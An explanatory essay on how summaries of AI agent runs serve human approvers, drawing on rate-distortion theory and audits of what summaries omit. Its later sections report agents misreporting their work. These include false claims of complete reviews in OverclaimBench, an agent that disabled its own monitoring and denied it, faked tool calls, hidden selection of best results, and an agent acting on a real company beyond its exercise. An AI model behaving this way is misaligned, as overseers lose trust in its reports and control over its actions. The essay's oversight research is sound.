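Reader studies find the limit of compression by trial and error. Rate-distortion theory, part of the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, instead calculates the least information a message must carry to keep its receiver's error within a given level. For an approval, this minimum is far below the length of any real summary. The reasons for the gap matter more than the minimum itself, because they explain what the rest of the summary is for.

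### The information in a verdict

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If a share p of requests is dangerous, the correct verdict on a request carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This quantity is the entropy of the verdict. It is 1 bit when p is one half but only 0.14 bit at a base rate of 2%, because anyone who guesses "acceptable" every time is already right 98% of the time. A fraction of a bit makes sense only as an average. For a thousand requests, the most compact list of the 20 or so dangerous ones takes about 141 bits.

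Mutual information is how much one thing reveals about another. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) defines it as the entropy of one minus the entropy it still has once the other is known. If summaries always settle the verdict, their mutual information with it is 0.14 bit, the verdict's full entropy. It is zero if they always leave the overseer's estimate of danger at 2%, however many true statements they contain.

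The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the smallest mutual information between the original and what the receiver ends up with that keeps the average distortion at or below D. Distortion is a number for how bad each mismatch is. Suppose a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so that D is the share of verdicts that are wrong. As long as D is below the base rate, the function is then

R(D) = H(base rate) − H(D).

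The overseer starts with an uncertainty of H(base rate) and may be left with H(D), where D is the allowed error rate, so the message has to supply the difference. At a base rate of 2%, allowing no errors takes 0.14 bit per request, and allowing a 0.5% error rate takes about 0.10 bit (0.141 − 0.045). Allowing a 2% error rate takes no information, because approving every request produces that rate.

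### Counting costs instead of errors

An overseer who approves everything lets through every dangerous action, so a measure that this policy can satisfy is a poor guide to approvals. The 0.5% target isn't much safer. The ideal code for that target misses about a quarter of the dangerous actions, because almost all of its permitted errors are wrongful approvals. The errors are concentrated there because the verdict "dangerous" is rare, and rare messages take the most bits to send.

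The table applies both measures to the storage bucket example, with a base rate of 2% and reading time left out. The loss is still 100 for a wrongful approval and 1 for a wrongful refusal. The last column is the mutual information between the overseer's verdict and the truth.

| Policy | Wrong verdicts | Cost per request | Bits per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 2.0% | 2.00 | 0 |
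| Refuse everything unread | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Read the short summary | 3.5% | 0.63 | 0.050 |
| Read the long summary | 5.1% | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| Ideal code for 0.5% errors | 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.096 |
| Ideal code for a cost of 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.039 |

An overseer who reads the long summary makes more errors than one who reads the short summary, and one who reads neither makes the fewest. But the overseer's decisions cost the least with the long summary and the most with no summary. The ideal code for minimizing errors needs more than twice as much information as the ideal code for minimizing cost, and its decisions still cost twice as much.

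Distortion should therefore measure how much worse the decision becomes. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, define a rate-distortion function in which distortion is regret, the gap between the reward of the best action and the reward of the chosen one. R(D) is then the least information about the situation needed to keep average regret within D. In their example, a military outpost has weather readings and full transcripts of intercepted messages, but the command center needs only enough of this to issue good orders. The outpost can leave out whatever the command center would have guessed and whatever wouldn't change the orders.

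The ideal code for cost reaches 0.25 by catching 99.9% of the dangerous actions and refusing 25% of the acceptable ones. Readers of the long summary reach the same cost by catching 90% and refusing 5%. Few engineers would accept an overseer who refused a quarter of their harmless requests. If an organisation finds the code's policy much worse than the long summary, it has probably set the cost of a wrongful refusal too low.

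### Why not just write "refuse"?

Every figure in the table is a small fraction of a bit. A perfect summariser could read all 600 steps of the storage run, work out the right verdict and give it in one word. *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression* (Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues, 2026) proves something close to this for a sender whose data a distant classifier will sort into categories. The sender must transmit at least its best guess at the category to reach the lowest possible error. In a test with pictures of the ten digits, that guess takes only 3.3 bits.

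If the verdict is always right, nobody needs an overseer. If the agent writes the summary, its verdict is usually worthless, because an agent that asks to delete a bucket has already concluded that it should. A verdict that is always "approve" has zero entropy, which means it gives the overseer no information.

A separate model could give a more informative verdict, but the overseer may know things that no log contains, such as a colleague's plan to use the bucket next week. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) is one attempt to model this mathematically. In its game, the AI and the human each observe something hidden from the other. The AI can act or ask, and the human can correct it only when it asks.

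The overseer may also have different priorities from the summariser. Suppose the summariser puts the chance of danger at 0.5% and treats a wrongful approval as 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The chance is below the resulting threshold of 1/101, so the summariser writes "approve". But the overseer knows that the bucket holds the only copy of the company's customer records, which makes a wrongful approval 1,000 times as bad and lowers the threshold to 1/1,001. The overseer should therefore refuse at 0.5%, but can't tell that from the word "approve".

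Finally, the overseer's job is to check the verdict, which requires the facts behind it. An overseer who sees only the word "approve" can obey or ignore it but can't find a mistake in it.

### Twenty possible objections

A summary therefore has to help with questions its writer can't foresee. Suppose an overseer might raise any one of 20 objections to a deletion, such as that another service uses the bucket, that the law requires the company to keep the files, or that no backup exists. Only the overseer knows which objection matters, and all 20 are equally likely to be the one. The log shows whether each objection holds. Each is as likely to hold as not, independently of the others.

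A summary written in advance must contain all 20 answers, which takes 20 bits. If the overseer can ask first, picking one of the 20 questions takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and the answer takes 1 bit. The exchange uses about 5.3 bits, and the overseer has to read only 1 of them. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, proves the result for two questions about a sound recording. A compressor must keep both independent facts unless it is given the question, in which case it can keep only the relevant one. Ivry adds that the saving can vanish or reverse in a real system, for instance when both questions depend on the same facts.

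The saving also depends on how predictable the answers are. If each objection holds only 2% of the time, all 20 answers together carry 20 × 0.14, or about 2.8 bits, which is less than it takes to specify which question to ask. The shortest summary then lists only the objections that hold, much like the reports from Russo and Van Roy's outpost. This works only if the overseer can rely on an omission to mean that the summariser checked the objection and found that it didn't hold, but in most summaries of agent runs an omission could equally mean that nobody checked.

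A summary with room for only half of the answers leaves the overseer guessing about the other half. If each question has two equally likely answers, the overseer is wrong 25% of the time overall, but 50% of the time on the missing questions. Ivry therefore accepts a compression setting only if the loss is tolerable for every kind of question the system must answer. In tests on five sets of questions with four audio models, some settings looked acceptable on average but made the answers to particular kinds of question much worse.

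No finite summary can prepare an overseer for endlessly many unrelated questions. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a finite record can still answer endlessly many questions if they depend on a common set of distinctions. Objections to a deletion seem to be like this, since many depend on what the bucket holds, who uses it and whether anyone could restore it. In another of the paper's examples, the evidence reveals two independent bits and every future question concerns the first. A record that also keeps the second is one bit larger and no more useful. The bucket's exact age may be similarly unnecessary in the summary of the storage run.

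The range of questions also matters more than whether a person or a program will receive the message. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) argue this in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, against the common division of compression methods into those for humans and those for machines. In one demonstration, they rebuilt photographs of birds from the data at a late stage of an image classifier. That data still produced the classifier's original labels, but the rebuilt pictures had lost much of the chestnut wing patch that distinguishes a blue grosbeak from an indigo bunting. On 60 test photographs, programs told the two species apart 93.3% of the time from the classifier's internal data and 82.5% from the rebuilt pictures.

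A summary that answers "will this break a running service?" may likewise be useless for answering "are we allowed to delete these records?" But Furutanpey and Bunte's argument concerns what the message must contain, not how well a given reader uses it. Ivry separates the two mathematically. The measured loss from compression reflects both the information lost and any change in the reader's ability to use what remains. Software and people may therefore need separate tests even when they answer the same question.

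### Errors that no length removes

The calculations so far have assumed that the trajectory determines the right verdict. In practice, the summariser has only the log, which may not be enough to determine it. Information theorists call this problem indirect source coding. As *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains, the sender computes the message from one variable (here, the log), but the receiver's success depends on another (the right verdict), which the sender can observe only through the first.

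Suppose the bucket's access log goes back 30 days, and another team's service uses the bucket once a quarter. The log may then look clean even though the deletion is dangerous. If that happens with one clean log in 200 (0.5%), the overseer should approve, at an expected loss of 0.5 per request. The expected loss would be the same after reading the whole trajectory, so a longer summary can't reduce it, though a longer log might. Soltanalian therefore compares the decision made from a record with the best decision the full evidence allows, which counts only the loss that compression adds.

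Discarding information early raises the lowest possible error rate. In one of Furutanpey and Bunte's examples, a source takes a value from 0 to 5, and the task is to say whether it is 3 or more. Random noise makes 5% of the correct answers unpredictable, so even an encoder that sees the exact value has an error rate of 5%. An encoder that sees only the pairs 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 can't tell 2 from 3, so its error rate is at least 20%, however many bits it sends. An agent that writes its summary from a condensed history is limited in the same way.

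### Ideal readers and busy ones

In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they support. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision if someone could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting parts or adding noise. More information therefore never hurts an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore the extra. For such an overseer, the full trajectory is at least as good as any honest summary of it.

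This comparison applies to a longer and a shorter summary if the longer one contains everything in the shorter one. Summaries written separately may not meet that condition, so the longer one isn't necessarily better. An organisation that wants to compare lengths fairly could build each longer summary by adding to the shorter one.

Real overseers also spend mental effort on what they read. The economist Christopher Sims modeled this in 2003 under the name rational inattention. In the version that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes, the decision-maker maximizes the expected payoff minus the mental effort of processing information, and that effort depends on how much the information reduces the entropy of their beliefs. It can then be rational to choose a less informative source that takes less effort. Someone choosing among many labels for an image, for example,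 might check a few and ignore the rest.

Under rational inattention, a helpful summary can make the final decision worse. Suppose reading the access log takes 10 minutes, at the earlier loss of 0.02 a minute, and shows for certain whether the deletion is dangerous. With no summary and a 2% chance of danger, the overseer's best choice without reading the log is to refuse, with an expected loss of 0.98. Reading the log brings a loss of only 0.20, so the overseer reads it and decides correctly every time. Now a usually reliable summary reports that nobody else uses the bucket, which lowers the chance of danger to 0.1%. Approving without the log now has an expected loss of 0.10, so the overseer stops reading it. The overseer is better off overall because it saves 10 minutes, but it now approves one dangerous deletion in every thousand such requests.

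*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves that AI advice can have this effect when it arrives before people decide what to look up for themselves. The loss is in the quality of the final action, before subtracting the effort of looking things up. An organisation may care more about this loss than the net figure, because the overseer saves the 10 minutes but the harm may fall on other people, who would have wanted the overseer to do the reading.

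The model is based on the assumption that readers know how valuable their attention is and use it well, which overrates a reviewer who tires, like the one Turan simulated. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies rational inattention to the feedback that people give when training AI systems, and concludes that oversight adds value only to the extent that it raises attention to the comparisons that matter. By that reasoning, 200 extra words help only if the overseer attends to the relevant ones.

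### Curves for real text

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the rate-distortion function to summaries. People read a summary directly, so its wording matters as well as its length, whereas the form of a compressed image file doesn't matter because software decodes it before anyone looks. In the adapted function, the rate is the length of the summary divided by the length of the text, and the distortion can be any measure of the difference between the two. Arda and Yener prove that no summariser can achieve an average distortion of D at a rate below a certain function of D.

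The proof uses the fact that an alphabet of A symbols allows only A^n different summaries of n symbols, which limits how many texts summaries of that length can distinguish. In the smallest example, the texts are 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and the permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111. A summary of up to three symbols can identify each text exactly. With a limit of two symbols, the lowest average distortion is 0.25, and with a limit of one it is 0.75.

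For a realistic test, Arda and Yener used news articles and three summarising models, with summaries ranging from about half the article's length down to a hundredth. A language model turned each text into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and distortion was the squared distance between the lists for article and summary. The calculated curve lay below the results of all three models, as a lower bound should. It was least accurate at low distortion, the region that matters most for approvals. The curve rises to infinity at zero distortion, although copying out the article achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1.

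The same counting shows that length hardly limits an approval. The articles contained about 30,000 different tokens, so one token can carry almost 15 bits. In principle, two tokens could hold all 20 answers in the objections example. A 400-word summary can hold thousands of bits, so when it omits the line about the other team's service, the cause is a poor choice of content rather than a lack of space.

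Distance in meaning is also a weak measure of that choice, since a summary can be close to the trajectory overall and still lack the decisive fact. Counting the questions a summary leaves unanswered is a better measure. In *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025) collect questions that a document can answer, write summaries of it at several lengths, and plot the share of questions answered wrongly against the summary's word count. They use the curves to compare two methods of summarising.

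*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a range of current language models and to 300 passages of about 5,000 tokens each. One model breaks each passage into assertions, from the main points down to the details, and writes questions about them. Another tries to answer the questions from summaries of increasing length. Separating the assertions by level of detail shows whether a summariser keeps the main points before adding details. Gong and colleagues warn that a real curve, unlike the theoretical one, may not fall steadily as summaries grow.

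They also calculate an ideal curve for each level by counting the words in each assertion and including the shortest assertions first. This answers the most questions per word, but it treats all questions at a level as equally important. If a run had 20 assertions, of which 19 took 8 words each and the decisive one, about the other team's service, took 25, the ideal summary would omit the decisive one at every length below 177 words. To use such a curve for approvals, researchers would have to weight each question by how bad it would be to decide without its answer.

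### The price of looking natural

Summaries also have to read like ordinary prose. Compression researchers have studied a similar demand on images, called a perception constraint, which requires the output to have the same statistical character as real pictures. Liyanaarachchi and colleagues note that it makes reconstructions more realistic but also increases distortion. A code that would otherwise return a blur has to fill in plausible detail, and some of that detail will be wrong.

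Their own results show that a familiar style can also help. They compressed photographs of house numbers for a classifier that had been trained only on handwritten digits and misread 89% of the original photographs. Making the output look like handwritten digits greatly reduced the errors, especially when the sender also transmitted its prediction of the digit. But a more natural look produced more errors in a version where the sender had no information about the separate digits and the output could differ widely from the photograph. The decoder was then generating convincing digits unrelated to the photograph.

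A language model that has to write a fluent summary from very little information could fail in the same way, by describing a typical storage clean-up instead of this one. Overseers probably read familiar prose faster than a list of log entries, but the danger comes when the writer must follow a strict style and is only loosely required to match the record.

### What the mathematics assumes

The rates in this theory are averages over long series of cases. The coding method that Liyanaarachchi and colleagues use in their proof needs, for n requests at an ideal rate of I bits each, at most nI + log₂(nI + 1) + 5 bits on average. At the 0.096 bit that corresponds to 0.5% errors, a thousand requests coded together need at most 108 bits, close to the ideal of 96. But overseers decide one request at a time and can't wait to code many together. For a single request, the method guarantees only 5.2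 bits or fewer on average, compared with the 1 bit needed for a plain yes or no.

The calculations also require known probabilities. Arda and Yener note that a string of ten words has about 10^50 possible forms, while their collection holds some 300,000 articles. They had to assume that the lists of numbers followed a bell-shaped distribution and that the texts were independent of each other. An organisation has far fewer records of dangerous agent actions, and successive requests from one agent are hardly independent. Its estimate of the base rate alone could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which was enough to change the best summary length in the earlier example.

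The theory also assumes an ideal encoder. With 10 bits for the 20 evenly balanced objections, an ideal code that encodes many requests together could reduce the error rate to 11% on every question, whereas a writer who simply states ten of the answers leaves an average error rate of 25%. The ideal code blends the answers into a message that only a matching decoder can read, so it wouldn't help a person reading a page of text.

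An ideal encoder also picks out the facts that matter without searching for them. A language model has to find one line at step 212 of 600 and identify it as relevant to the deletion. If the agent condenses its history at step 300, it has to identify the line as relevant before it has proposed deleting anything.

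## What summaries of agent runs leave out

A summary may omit the line from step 212 even when there is room for it, because the account of what the agent did makes sense without it. Several other kinds of fact are just as easy to leave out.

### Facts that go missing

The simplest detail a summary can leave out is the exact target of the action. An overseer may read in a summary that the agent plans to delete "the old log bucket" when the command would delete every bucket whose name begins with "logs", including one that another team set up last month.

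Agents also make changes during a run that have little to do with the final request. In the storage run, the agent might have loosened the bucket's access permissions to list the files and never tightened the permissions again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that renamed an account and never restored the old name. For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

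Instructions rarely cover everything, so agents fill the gaps with their own assumptions. The engineer wanted more free space, and the agent may have decided that any bucket without new files for 90 days could be deleted. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more alarming case that Anthropic reported. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. A summary that called the company "the target" would have hidden the assumption that the rest of the run depended on.

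When a summary reports that an agent found nothing, the overseer may not be able to tell why. "No other users found" could mean that the agent read a complete access log, that the log was empty because someone had switched logging off, or that the agent never looked. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence of what medical researchers' work has achieved. Before it finishes, the agent must mark every part of its file as found, confirmed absent, or searched and empty. An approval screen could use the same labels for backups, owners and dependent services, with a further label for anything the agent didn't check.

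Sources matter because "the bucket is unused" deserves more trust if it comes from the access log than from a two-year-old note. In the test by Arvan and colleagues, two staff members checked 507 of the agent's findings, and one or both rejected 93. Poor sourcing was the main problem in 45 of the 93, with a weak source in 33 cases, a missing source in eight and an unreachable or mismatched source in four. This agent's designers had required it to attach a source to every finding, so summaries without that requirement probably do worse.

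A summary can remove uncertainty by changing "appears to be unused" to "is unused". It can also omit whether anyone could reverse the action, which often depends on settings that the command doesn't show, such as whether a storage bucket keeps old versions of its files. A true statement about backups can also be misleading. In the DataTalks.Club case, "snapshots exist" would have been accurate only until the agent ran the command, which deleted the snapshots too.

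### Inventions, copied errors and misleading combinations

Summaries have three other faults that an overseer may later mistake for omission. They need different checks, and a longer summary won't necessarily fix them.

An invention is a statement with no basis in the trajectory, such as "the owner confirmed that the bucket is unused" when the agent asked nobody. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured mistakes at each stage of three multi-agent research systems. Components that condensed one document at a time had mistake rates between 0.9% and 14.9%, with the highest from a small model. A component that summarised all the documents from a search together had a rate of 62.0%. Summarising a 600-step trajectory in one go is closer to summarising many documents together.

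A summary can also be wrong because it accurately repeats an error in the log. Suppose a file wrongly describes a storage bucket as a duplicate, and the agent notes this at step 40. Every later summary may repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs, in which the error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that a summary of the agent's conclusions will often repeat the mistake and omit the evidence against it.

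The log itself may be false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An organisation that relies on the log should therefore keep it where the agent can't edit it.

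True statements can mislead in combination. "The finance team moved to new storage in May, and the bucket has not grown since" suggests that the finance team owned the bucket and has abandoned it, but both statements could be true while another team's service overwrites the same file every day. Hu and colleagues tested how readily language models infer such links. Their system arranged true posts about six news events to hint at rumours without stating them, and 14 models judged 1,090 rumours on this evidence. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65%. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death, and the model concluded that he was the first victim. The experiment had no human readers, but a model summarising an agent's log could make the same kind of error and state a suggested link as fact before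 any person sees it.

Agents can leave important information out of their summaries even when no one is trying to fool them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Without the effect of selecting the best results, little of the claimed improvement remained.

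A longer summary can include facts that a shorter one omits. It can reveal an error copied from the run only if the added text includes evidence against that error, and each added sentence could also introduce a made-up detail.

### How qualifications disappear

The best measurements of how often summaries drop qualifications come from summaries of scientific papers, where researchers can compare the wording with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, made this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it replaced a quantified subject with a general one ("75% of participants" becoming "patients"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

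Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries of those abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. When the researchers told these models to avoid inaccuracies, the counts rose to 87, 80 and 93 respectively. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. For full-length articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

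The count includes changes of tense that many readers would consider harmless, and newer models have since replaced all ten. But a change of tense can matter in an approval. A summary may turn "No other service wrote to the bucket in the 30 days covered by the log" into "no other service writes to the bucket", which gives the overseer no reason to wonder about a service that uses it once a quarter.

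*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined whether language models preserve certainty when they rewrite text. Depending on the model and task, up to 75% of rewritten texts expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. One model, for example, turned a tentative radiology finding into a definite one. By the fifth paraphrase of a medical text, the models' tendency to raise certainty had grown by another 13 to 20 percentage points. An agent that condenses its history several times during a long run puts its early doubts through a similar series of rewrites.

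Summaries may be especially likely to drop informal doubts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese health videos with summaries of them. Formal expressions of uncertainty were slightly more common in the summaries, but this didn't make up for the loss of conversational hesitation. If an agent writes "hmm, someone might still need this" in its reasoning at step 212, a summariser is likely to leave the remark out.

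Studies conflict on how to fix this. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that greedy decoding consistently increased the distortion of certainty. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable next token, which is what a model does at a temperature of zero. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so both results may be right. In the second study, prompts that asked models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. An organisation can't assume that a setting or instruction that worked elsewhere will work for its own summariser.

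### What agents report about their own work

An agent's final message is also a summary of its run, and often the only one the overseer gets. Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench to test how accurate these messages are. It consists of five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a group of mathematical proofs. The files in each task fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip files for lack of space.

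A program recorded what each agent had read. It used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Another model then judged what the agent told the user about the review's coverage in its final message and written report. The files also contained planted defects that a good review should report. The table shows the results of 1,140 runs by 12 models.

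| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user by making a false claim or staying silent about the gap. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent in its 61 incomplete runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of them. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims in 82 incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in 54. An overseer could guard against silence with a required field for unread files, but would need an independent record of which files the agent read to catch a false claim.

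These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. But the instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so each agent had an obvious opportunity to admit a gap.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents increased the share of runs that covered every file, but it didn't make the reports more honest. When reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Training against false claims has not solved the problem either. OpenAI had trained an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but the GPT-5.6 models, released later, were misleading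 in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Agents can also make false reports about safety controls. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a case OpenAI described in October 2026, in which an agent weakened monitoring during routine coding work and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that the weakening might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. An overseer who trusted the agent's denial would have been wrong, and could have found this out by comparing the code before and after the agent's work.

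### Informed oversight

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more general problem, which he called informed oversight, years before companies began to use LLM agents. When people train an agent by rating its actions, the agent can earn a high rating for an action that only looks good if it knows something relevant that its overseer doesn't. For example, an agent that is rated highly whenever its owner's network seems to have escaped attack could earn that rating by stopping the attackers or by disabling the alarms.

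In Christiano's account, the overseer has to learn the facts that the agent knows. This is demanding, though less so than understanding everything about how the agent works. Showing the overseer everything the agent sees isn't enough, because the agent may learn a great deal from a stream of network traffic that means nothing to a person.

If the overseer refused every action whose reasons they didn't understand, many of those refusals would be wrongful, because some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover or explain. An agent that can't take such actions will be less useful than one that can.

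The overseer could instead ask the agent to explain its action. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to maximize the sum of two scores, the overseer's rating of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that these scores conflict when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer would rate the bucket deletion 10 without knowing about the other team's service and 2 after learning of it, and mentioning the service adds 5 for informativeness. The agent then scores 10 if it leaves the service out and only 7 if it mentions it. The more a fact would lower the rating, the larger the bonus needed to make the agent disclose it, so the facts that count most against an action are the hardest to obtain this way.

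Smyth and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may create a similar incentive. If graders see only the final report, they may give an agent a lower score for admitting partial coverage than for claiming full coverage. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The storage run is an easier case than the one that worried Christiano, because anyone who reads step 212 of the log can find the decisive fact. An agent may also act on patterns it learned in training, which do not appear in any log. Its written reasoning may not reveal them either. According to research reviewed in *Beyond fabrication*, models' stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced their answers.

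### Who should write the summary

Having the agent write the summary takes the least extra computation, because it has already processed the run. It may also be the only writer that can report what it assumed and why it chose this bucket. But its reports are unreliable in the ways that OverclaimBench measured, and it may be working from a condensed history of the run.

A separate model has no earlier claims to defend and can read the whole trajectory, including evidence that the agent ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists independent judges that read such evidence among the controls that would cover most of the failures it studied. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to have a separate model summarize a run. A program extracts the actions from a software agent's log, and a model then fills in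 four fields: the goal, the context explored, the edits made and an overview of the path taken. The model is told to describe observable actions without judging whether they were correct or guessing at reasoning it can't see.

Those instructions should discourage invention, but the four fields have no obvious place for failed searches, assumptions the agent made without asking, or whether an action can be undone. Duan and colleagues designed the summaries to help estimate agents' scores on tests, where these things matter less. They also gave the summarising model a correct solution to each task so that it could pick out the relevant files, but an approval system has no such solution. The results of *Who is the Agent to Blame?* suggest that a separate model might make fewer mistakes if it summarised the run in parts, although merging the parts means rewriting them again, which can remove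 doubts.

The third option is a program that fills in fixed fields by copying values from the log or requesting them from the cloud service. It can list the exact command, every bucket affected, the time of the last write and whether anyone could recover the files. It doesn't change "may" to "is", and it shows the same fields every time, so an overseer can notice a blank one. But it covers only what its designers anticipated. If no field shows which services use the bucket, every summary will omit the line from step 212. Programs can also fill a gap with something misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the run and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

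It is probably sensible to combine them. The program would supply the target, scope, side effects and reversibility. The separate model would look for evidence against the request, and the agent would list its assumptions, labelled as its own account. An organisation can measure on its own runs whether this works better than any single writer.

### A retention audit

A retention audit measures how many decisive facts remain in summaries of each length. First, people who know the work mark the decisive facts in a set of trajectories without looking at any summaries. For the storage run, they might list "another team's service wrote to the bucket yesterday (step 212)". The summariser then summarises every run at several lengths, preferably more than once at each, because a language model may include a fact in one attempt and leave it out of the next.

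Finally, someone compares each summary with the list and marks every fact as stated, vague, missing or contradicted. Only "stated" counts as retained. When Smyth and colleagues scored the reporting of planted defects, they used the reasonable rule that a paraphrase counted if a reader would recognize the same underlying problem. By that rule, "Some recent activity in the bucket" would fail, since it doesn't reveal that another team depends on the files. It also helps to record what kind of fact each one is. If summaries mostly lose targets and scope, a program can supply those directly, but lost assumptions need a different remedy.

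The share retained can be combined with two facts about the reader to predict the catch rate. Take a set of dangerous actions, each with one decisive fact, and let r be the share of summaries that retain it. Let s be the share of actions that overseers refuse when the summary shows the fact, and f the share they refuse when it doesn't. A share r of the actions falls in the first group and 1 − r in the second, so

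catch rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

With r = 0.8, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the catch rate is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. The overseers miss the other 27% of dangerous actions, and the same formula divides those misses into two parts:

1 − catch rate = (1 − s) + (1 − r) × (s − f) = 0.10 + 0.17.

Readers account for 0.10 of the loss, which would remain even if every summary contained the decisive fact, because people in user studies sometimes miss errors they are shown. The other 0.17 comes from summaries that omit the fact. Perfect summaries would raise the catch rate to 0.90, while perfect readers with the existing summaries would raise it only to 0.81, so in this example it makes sense to improve the summaries first.

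The next table applies the formula at three lengths, with invented retention rates and the same readers throughout.

| Summary length | Facts retained (r) | Missed because of the summary | Missed because of the reader | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 400 words | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 1,200 words | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The last row may be too optimistic, because people may be more likely to overlook a fact in 1,200 words than in 400. If s fell to 0.70 at that length, the catch rate would be 0.67, lower than with the 400-word summary. An audit measures only r, so it can rule out a length at which summaries omit too many facts, but it can't show that a longer summary leads to better decisions.

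OverclaimBench provides real figures for a similar calculation in which the agent is the reader. Agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Overall, they reported about half of the defects, which implies that they had read all the relevant lines for about 60% of those planted. By the formula, reading all the evidence would have reduced the share of defects they missed by about 33 percentage points, to about 17%. A retention audit of the agents' summaries would not detect the loss from unread evidence, because it checks only for facts that reached the trajectory.

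Overseers' false-alarm rate is a convenient estimate of f, but using it assumes that a dangerous action whose summary lacks the decisive fact looks just like an acceptable one. The true value would be higher if other details in the summary aroused suspicion, and lower if the summary contained a false reassurance. At the retention rate of 0.8, the assumption hardly matters, since raising f from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the catch rate only from 0.73 to 0.76. At 0.4, the same change raises it from 0.39 to 0.48. Researchers who test very short summaries should therefore measure f directly, by showing overseers summaries of dangerous actions that omit the decisive fact.

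The audit also needs enough cases to estimate r precisely. If 40 of 50 decisive facts survive, the 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.67 to 0.89. The predicted catch rate could then be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.80, even if s and f were known exactly.

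## Building test cases with known right answers

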